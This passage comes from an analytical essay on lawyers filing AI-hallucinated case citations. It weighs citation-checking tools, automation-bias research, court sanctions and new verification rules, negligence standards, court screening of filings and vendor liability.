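The most serious objection concerns the fourth step. The practitioner points out that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos, expert reports and even court documents drafted by partners. If they would have read the cases anyway, only the extra checking counts as work added by AI. The commenter replies that AI adds a new kind of work, because a lawyer can spend a long time looking for a case that doesn't exist.

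The answer depends on the task, as an example with invented hours shows. In both tasks, the lawyer reads every cited case.

| Hours of work | Long brief, no AI | Long brief, AI | Research memo, no AI | Research memo, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding cases | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Reading them | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Writing or editing | 12 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Replacing bad citations and finding omitted cases | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
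| Total | 20 | 12 | 6 | 5.5 |

AI saves eight hours on the brief, mostly in writing, but only half an hour on the memo. Yuvaraj's argument is therefore plausible for research but much weaker for long drafting tasks, especially if the lawyer already knows the cases. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly distinguishes low-stakes tasks, which need only light verification, from core legal work, which needs a lot.

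The trials with law students support the claim that AI saves time on drafting, but they didn't measure how long it would have taken to verify everything. The practitioner on Slaw complains that Yuvaraj has no time-and-motion data, but cites only an industry study in reply.

The argument also assumes that lawyers will do the checking. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that they do, because sanctions and malpractice claims make skipping the check more expensive than doing it. This describes the incentive well, but more than 800 cases involving licensed lawyers show that it doesn't work on everyone.

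### Does a checker reduce errors or replace reading?

A citation checker could weaken the paradox by reducing the time lawyers spend looking for invented cases, but it could also tempt them to skip reading the cases they cite. Its effect on the number of errors in filings depends on how much less carefully lawyers read once they have it.

Suppose a lawyer who reads without a checker catches a share h of the errors. With a checker that catches a share r, the lawyer's own reading catches only h′ of the rest. If the lawyer fixes everything the checker flags, the checker reduces the number of errors when

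(1 − r) × (1 − h′) < 1 − h

Suppose a careful lawyer catches 90% of errors by reading, and a checker performs like the GPT-5 agent in Liu and colleagues' test.

| Error | Checker catches | Errors left by reading alone | Errors left by the checker alone | The lawyer's own reading must still catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 100% | 10% | 0% | Nothing |
| Misdescribed holding | 83% | 10% | 17% | More than 40% |
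| Wrong page | 53% | 10% | 47% | More than 79% |

For invented cases, the checker helps even if the lawyer stops reading. For misdescribed holdings, it helps unless the lawyer becomes much less careful. For wrong pages, even a small lapse in care makes the result worse than having no checker. A lawyer who would catch only half of the errors by reading is better off with the checker for all three types, even if they stop reading.

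A checker is likely to help careless lawyers most and could harm careful ones who come to depend on it. The lawyers in Noland and Lacey hadn't checked the sources themselves, so even a mediocre checker would probably have improved their briefs. But someone who ignores the whole draft may ignore the checker's warnings too.

The share of remaining errors that lawyers catch when they have a checker, h′, is unknown. Tests of checkers mostly measure the software's verdicts, not what people do with them. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes the related argument that a lawyer can certify that a review took place, but nobody knows whether it was effective without measuring how often the tool and the review fail on similar tasks.

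A randomised trial could measure over-reliance. One group of lawyers would check briefs by reading, and another would also have an AI checker. The briefs should contain planted errors of several types, including some that the checker is known to miss, and nobody should tell the lawyers how many there are. The researchers would count the errors left in each brief, the good citations that lawyers removed, the cases they opened, and the time they took.

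To detect a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of errors caught, a trial would need roughly 300 planted errors in each group, for example ten errors for each of 30 lawyers. In practice it would need more, because results from the same lawyer tend to be similar. It should also last several weeks, since lawyers may read carefully on the first day and less carefully after 20 clean reports. A law firm could collect weaker evidence more cheaply by having someone check a random sample of filings by hand before and after it adopts a checker.

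### Loss of skill and fatigue from false alarms

A lawyer who gets used to a checker might also become worse at reading without it. The best-known evidence for this comes from medicine. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to help find polyps during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. Finding a polyp on a moving image is also a very different skill from reading a court decision.

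Too many warnings can make people ignore them. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied reminders in a system for primary care. Clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept reminders with each additional one they received during a visit. The study was observational, and a reminder to offer a vaccine differs from a warning about a false citation. But when few citations are bad, many tools' warnings would be mostly false, which could plausibly have the same effect on lawyers. If so, lawyers using a checker with high recall would catch fewer errors than its recall suggests.

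### Remedies that researchers have tested

Some checkers try to prevent over-reliance by showing the source beside the claim. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested a similar idea on 308 people answering factual questions with AI help. When the AI explained its answers, people relied on them more, whether they were right or wrong. When it gave sources, people relied less on its wrong answers. The participants weren't lawyers checking a brief, but the result suggests that a source is more useful to lawyers than a persuasive explanation.

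The displayed passage has to come from the source, because a model may describe support that isn't there, as GPT-5 did in Verma's test. Even a genuine passage can mislead if the tool picks the wrong part of an opinion or leaves out a condition in the next paragraph, so the display should make it easy to open the full opinion at that passage.

Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think harder. Their 199 participants used AI advice to choose healthier ingredients for meals. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. Lawyers might likewise stop using a checker that made them judge every citation before it showed its result, and such a checker would save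 them little time.

As a compromise, a firm could require this for only a few citations in each brief, chosen at random from those the checker has passed. The lawyer would open the case, mark the sentence that supports the claim, and then see the checker's verdict. This would also give the firm data on what the checker misses. None of these trials tested such a design.

They didn't test recorded decisions either, although Clearbrief's checker lets staff note how they dealt with each warning. A record would help a supervising partner see which citations a colleague has opened, and might have prevented the confusion between the two firms in Lacey. But a signature or a ticked box can be as empty as the associate's email to Wilner. *My worst nightmare as an AI using lawyer*, a lawyer's post on a software company's forum, describes a Mississippi case in which local lawyers on both sides had attested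 to reviewing briefs that contained AI errors. A record that requires the supporting sentence and its page number would be harder to complete without opening the case.

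## Who is responsible for checking

Courts hold the person who signs a filing responsible for its citations, whether they came from a colleague, a client or an AI tool. Most have relied on old rules, but several adopted new ones in 2026.

### What a lawyer promises by signing

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in a US federal trial court, lawyer or not, certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. The signer must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", which does not require a perfect result.

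Rule 11 doesn't cover every AI error. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal case in the Eastern District of North Carolina about drug coverage under a military health plan, a government lawyer used AI to redraft a brief after accidentally overwriting it. The brief attributed invented quotations and holdings to real appeals court decisions, and cited page 296 of an opinion that ends on page 295. Magistrate Judge Robert Numbers relied on the court's inherent power to punish abuse of the judicial process, because Rule 11 covers legal arguments and the lawyer's were valid.

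The lawyer said the errors were unintentional because he had meant to check the draft. Judge Numbers disagreed, because the lawyer had chosen to use AI and had told his assistant to file the result, and by 2026 anyone could foresee that AI might invent legal authority. The judge wrote that a lawyer who hands core research and writing to AI "assumes the risk" of fictitious citations. The sanction was only a public reprimand, because the lawyer had already lost his job.

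State professional rules add duties, and most states base these rules on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Rule 1.1 requires competence. Rule 3.3, on candour, forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court and requires them to correct any important false statement they made earlier. Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require lawyers to supervise colleagues and assistants.

The association applied these rules to AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. Under this advisory opinion, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool by hand on a sample of contracts may not need to reread every contract it summarises. The opinion is stricter about court filings, where lawyers must review the AI's output, including its citations, and correct any errors.

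In February 2026, the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $1,000 over fabrications by ChatGPT. It called her conduct reckless because she had completely failed to confirm that the cases existed and supported her propositions (Colorado Politics, 2026). Under that standard, a lawyer has to check both that a case exists and that it supports the point it is cited for.

### Owning up to an error

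Courts often treat a lawyer's explanation for an error as seriously as the error itself. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a lawyer's reply brief contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. She told the Fifth Circuit that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, but the judges looked up the case summaries on the free databases she named and found none of the quotations. Elrod (2026) fined her $2,500 and wrote that the sanction would probably have been lighter if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

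A federal public defender in North Carolina reported her own AI errors, and the court simply let her file a corrected document. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Ninth Circuit has likewise written, in an order that binds later courts, that there is "no upside to denying the use of generative AI".

Fines are also rising. A New York judge put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000, but an Oregon court has fined a lawyer $15,500, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. In March 2026, the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each and ordered them to pay their opponents' legal fees (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Lawyers Citing Nonexistent Cases Ordered to Pay Opponents' Attorney Fees, Double Costs*, 2026). An Illinois appeals court imposed a $15,000 fine in July, which it described as a deterrent (ABA Journal, *Appeals court imposes higher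 sanction on attorney to deter 'unacceptable' misuse*).

### New rules for people who file documents

The Supreme Court of Florida (2026) changed its filing rule in May (order SC2026-0673). Since June 15, everyone who signs a document filed in a Florida court, including people without lawyers, represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Courts can impose sanctions ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, after giving the signer notice and a chance to respond. A companion order bars local courts from requiring filers to disclose AI use or certify accuracy, because such requirements had come to vary from court to court.

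Other courts have written rules specifically about AI. The table shows what they require and whether software alone could satisfy them.

| Court | What the filer has to do | Must a person do the checking? |
|---|---|---|
| Florida state courts | Represent that authorities exist and are accurately cited | The rule doesn't specify a method |
| Tenth Circuit, from January 2027 | Certify that a human verified all authorities and quotations | Yes |
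| One federal judge in Colorado | Certify in every filing whether AI helped to draft it, and that someone reviewed any AI text | Yes |
| Shawnee County, Kansas | Disclose AI content and check it with printed reports, traditional databases "or other reliable means" | Probably |
| New York state courts (suggested rule for judges) | Review the document and "independently ensure" that nothing in it is fabricated | Probably |

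The Tenth Circuit adopted its human fact-check rule in November 2026. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that judges may strike a document, treat the affected issue as waived, or dismiss the appeal. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that the version proposed in September also covered the accuracy of the legal analysis. The Colorado requirement comes from the U.S. District Court's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025).

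In Kansas, Shawnee County District Court's *DCR 3.125 Pleadings Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) is the most open to interpretation. A lawyer could call a well-tested checker a "reliable means", but the rule also warns that AI may be untrustworthy without human verification. Connecticut now requires independent verification of AI-generated citations and evidence, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. A Pennsylvania committee is considering a rule too (Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026)).

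The Fifth Circuit had considered and rejected a certificate like the Tenth Circuit's. Many of the 13 public comments argued that existing rules already required accuracy, and Elrod wrote in *Fletcher* that those rules were well suited to AI cases. The Tenth Circuit's clerk agreed that the duty already existed but said filers kept ignoring it. Florida's approach seems better to the extent that a false citation does the same harm whoever wrote it. It also avoids disputes over which software counts as AI. A certificate might still prompt some people to check, but no one seems to have studied whether it does.

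Florida's wording is also stricter than Rule 11's. The signer vouches for the general grounds of a document only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but that phrase doesn't apply to the new clause on citations. Under a literal reading, a lawyer who opened every case but mistyped one page number has broken the rule.

Even the orders that punish false citations contain small errors. *Fletcher* cites page 151 of the *Mata* decision, which begins on page 443. *Fivehouse* quotes Rule 11's clause on legal arguments as 11(b)(3), but it is 11(b)(2). No sensible judge would fine a lawyer for either. Florida's judges can decline to impose a sanction, so in practice the signer's care will probably affect the penalty. It is less clear whether "accurately cited" covers a misdescribed holding.

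### The English position after Ayinde

In June 2025, the High Court in London decided two cases together under the name *Ayinde v Haringey*. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that didn't exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 cited cases didn't exist. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives or a reputable publisher's database. The same duty applies to a lawyer who relies on somebody else's research.

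The judges compared this to relying on a trainee's work. They also called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps, and warned that penalties could include contempt of court or, in the worst cases, referral to the police.

The ruling hasn't ended the problem. Lee knew of two or three British incidents in February 2025 and had listed 100 by October 2026. Of these, 61% were in the Employment Tribunals, the First-tier Tribunal or the Upper Tribunal. Many people appear in tribunals without a lawyer, and the professional duties described in *Ayinde* don't bind them.

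### Colleagues, firms and opponents

A firm can share the blame even if it had a good policy. In Landberg v. City of New York, the plaintiff's lawyer filed an appeal brief with three nonexistent cases and an invented quotation from the state's highest court. He admitted breaking his firm's rule that lawyers must personally review AI research (Loudon, 2026, *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing*). In June 2026, the court fined him $8,000 and the firm $2,500.

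Rule 11 makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. Courts can be more lenient with a lawyer who played a small part. A federal judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two, sparing the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

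The *Landberg* judges also asked why the opposing lawyers had said nothing. The City's lawyer said she had concentrated on the part of the brief that concerned her client. Justice Valerie Brathwaite Nelson told the landowner's lawyer that "it was your responsibility also to alert the court", according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*. *Courts in New York Continue to Crack Down on Attorneys' Faulty Reliance* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the written decision criticised both opposing lawyers but sanctioned neither.

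Some judges have suggested that lawyers should also check their opponents' citations. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, about half the cases cited in a brief didn't exist or were wrongly attributed to the Seventh Circuit. The Seventh Circuit fined the lawyer who signed it $5,000 and asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed. A federal court in Texas has also urged lawyers to flag their opponents' errors. In *Noland*, a California court awarded the opposing side no money, partly because it hadn't spotted the fake citations.

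These statements describe what judges expect, but they don't yet create an enforceable duty to check every citation from the other side. The Model Rules on candour mostly cover what a lawyer tells the court, not what the opponent does. Another model rule requires lawyers to report serious misconduct to a disciplinary body only if they know about it, which gives them an incentive not to check. The *Landberg* remarks push against that incentive.

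The judge in *Fivehouse* noted that not every client can pay a lawyer to study every case the opponent cites. A checker is useful because a lawyer can run it on the other side's brief and then read the cases it flags. UIC Law Library points out that checking an opponent's citations also serves the client, since exposing a fake authority weakens the other side's argument.

### Is running a checker reasonable care?

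A lawyer who missed a false citation might offer this defence:

1. A lawyer must take reasonable care to ensure that citations are correct.
2. A good checker catches more errors than a hurried human.
3. Therefore, a lawyer who runs a good checker has taken reasonable care.

Rule 11 and ordinary negligence law require reasonable care, while Florida's rule, read literally, requires accurate citations. Some courts also require a particular kind of care. The court in *Noland*, for example, said lawyers have a "fundamental duty" to read the authorities they cite.

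Whether the second premise is true depends on the type of error. It is almost certainly true for invented cases, because a lawyer who doesn't open the cited cases will notice only the ones that look odd, and the GPT-5 agent caught every invented case in the Princeton test. The agent did less well on misdescribed holdings and much worse on wrong page numbers, and the test didn't cover overturned cases. None of the studies compared a checker with hurried lawyers on the same briefs, and a lawyer who knows an area well might spot a misdescribed leading case even in a quick read.

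The law holds lawyers to the standard of a reasonably careful lawyer, so doing better than a hurried or careless colleague isn't enough. In *Fivehouse*, the lawyer said he had panicked, but the judge pointed out that he had more than a week left before the deadline.

A further objection is that a lawyer can't delegate this duty. In Del Biaggio v. Bansen (July 2026), a California lawyer added AI-generated quotations to a brief and asked his paralegal to verify them, but she thought he had already done so. The appeals court wrote that relying on the paralegal "would have been inappropriate even if it had not gone awry", because state bar guidance requires a lawyer to review AI output (Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026)). The court fined him $1,500. Since even a trained paralegal's check isn't enough in California, a program's check is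 very unlikely to meet the requirement.

Lawyers already rely on junior colleagues and citators, which also make mistakes, and this is a good argument against demanding that AI checkers be perfect. But both comparisons have limits. A partner can ask an associate what a case decided and why it helps, and the associate has professional duties of their own. A citator checks every later decision, which nobody could do by hand, whereas a tool that checks whether a case supports a claim saves a lawyer ten minutes of reading one opinion. It is therefore easier to justify relying on software to find out whether a case exists or is still good law than to find out what it says.

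Lawyers also use their judgement when they read cases. The quotations in *Del Biaggio* supported the lawyer's exact point, and one was supposedly from a 26-year-old decision of the state's supreme court. The judges thought this should have made him suspicious, since he had researched the same issue in the trial court and hadn't found these quotations. A checker without information about his earlier research couldn't have flagged them for that reason. A lawyer who reads the cited case may also find a condition or a weak point that the opponent will use.

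Some citations need less attention than others. Lawyers often cite a familiar case for a rule that nobody disputes, and rereading it each time adds to the client's bill with little benefit. *Del Biaggio* refers to a duty to personally review the "principal legal authority" behind an argument, which is narrower than the duty in *Noland*. A lawyer could reasonably read every case the argument depends on and, for routine citations, read only the passage the checker displays. None of these rulings approves that approach, though, and the wording in *Noland* would forbid it.

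A checker may still help a lawyer who gets something wrong. The Tenth Circuit called the lawyer before it reckless because she had done no verification. A lawyer who ran a checker and followed up its warnings could better argue that they were merely careless. But the checker's record would hurt a lawyer who ignored a warning, because it would show that they had reason to doubt the citation.

### Could it become negligent not to run one?

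American courts have long held that common practice isn't always careful enough. In a 1932 case, The T.J. Hooper, tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radio receivers, but the federal appeals court in New York held the owner liable for not having them, because radios were cheap and the loss was large.

Citation checkers are cheap too. Suppose a lawyer pays $20 to check a brief and spends 15 minutes reviewing the warnings at $400 an hour, for a total of $120. If a missed fake typically costs $10,500, the total of the fines in *Landberg*, the check pays for itself if it prevents one such outcome in about 87 briefs. Black calls the right tool a "necessary insurance policy" but advises firms to compare costs, since traditional research may sometimes be cheaper than AI drafting plus checking.

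The argument for using a citation checker is strongest for a lawyer who drafts with AI and wants to rely on a quick review. It is weak for a lawyer who has opened every case and so already knows the cases exist. A lawyer who has read none of them is at fault with or without a checker. The courts in *Fletcher*, *Fivehouse*, *Landberg* and *Del Biaggio* all faulted lawyers for failing to verify or read the cases they cited, not for failing to buy software.

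A client who sued for malpractice would also have to show that the missing check caused a loss. This is easy if the court dismissed the appeal because the brief cited an invented case that a free lookup would have exposed. If the brief instead misdescribed a real case's holding, the client would need evidence that a checker would probably have caught the error, and makers have published almost no independent figures on how often their tools do so. If reliable tests appear and most firms adopt checkers, failing to run one on an AI-drafted brief could well become negligent. Many lawyers already believe that skipping the citator is negligent.

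### Should courts screen filings automatically?

Courts could also run a checker themselves. Liu and colleagues suggest screening documents at or before filing, so that clerks spend less time chasing false citations. They note that 633,000 federal civil cases were pending in 2025.

The best argument for screening is that the present safeguards are unreliable. In *Landberg*, neither opponent reported the fakes, and the judges found them while preparing for the hearing. The judge in *Fivehouse* warned that some judges lack the time to verify every citation and that a ruling based on fabricated law could deny the losing party due process. In *Moore*, an appeal by a woman without a lawyer, the Tenth Circuit (2025) checked the citations itself and couldn't find 11 of her cases on Westlaw. Westlaw has gaps, but gaps alone are very unlikely to explain 11 missing cases in one brief.

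Screening would save much of this work. Suppose a court receives 1,000 briefs with 20 citations each, and 1% of the 20,000 citations are faulty. A checker with 85% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would correctly flag 170 citations and wrongly flag 990. At five minutes each, clerks would need about 97 hours to review the flagged citations, compared with nearly 1,700 hours to look up every citation. Thirty faulty citations would still get through, and judges might read less carefully if they assumed the software had caught everything.

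The 990 false flags are the main argument against screening. If even a few reached a judge unreviewed, honest filers would be accused of inventing cases. In the Princeton test, agents wrongly flagged between 11% and 66% of the real cases missing from CourtListener's lookup. A court with Westlaw access can clear most of these flags in minutes, but a filer without it may have no way to prove that a case exists.

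New York's courts forbid staff to upload filings to any generative AI program that doesn't run on a private model, according to Ropes & Gray, so a clerk there can't check a brief's citations by pasting it into a public chatbot. A court would have to buy or build a secure system and test it on its own filings.

Automated citation checks could help or harm people without lawyers the most. Judges already tend to be lenient with them. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Go Easy on Non-Lawyers' AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that New York judges aren't imposing large fines on them. A few weeks earlier, the *Landberg* court had fined a father in a custody dispute only $250 for citing one nonexistent case. A private warning before filing would be better than even a small fine, because the person could remove the citation. But if a court automatically rejected flagged documents, someone with a valid case could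 miss a deadline because the database lacked a decision they cited.

A fair system would warn the filer first, accept the document anyway, and have a clerk review any remaining flags before a judge saw them. Liu and colleagues also want courts to give people without lawyers accessible checking tools and to explain hallucinations in the guides written for them. They cite New Jersey's December 2024 guide as an example that mentions neither AI nor sanctions.

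As of December 2026, no court appears to have announced that it automatically checks the citations in every filing. The nearest example Liu and colleagues give is a project by Stanford and Los Angeles County, which uses AI to look for defects in default judgments (rulings against a party who never responded). Judges can run individual briefs through commercial products, such as the judges' edition of Thomson Reuters' analyzer, but the judge chooses which ones to check.

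### Can a lawyer blame the vendor?

Courts impose these sanctions on the people who appear before them, and a faulty tool is a poor excuse. To recover the money from the tool's maker, a lawyer has to bring a separate claim, such as breach of contract or misleading advertising. Software contracts commonly disclaim any promise of accuracy and limit damages, often to the fees paid, so a lawyer should read those clauses before relying on the product.

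Advertising could give a lawyer a stronger claim against the tool's maker than the contract does. A promise of "hallucination-free" citations or "100% certainty" is specific enough for a court to test. The maker would probably answer that it meant only that the links work or that the tool doesn't use generative AI. It could also argue that lawyers can't reasonably rely on such a promise, because courts require them to check the cases themselves.
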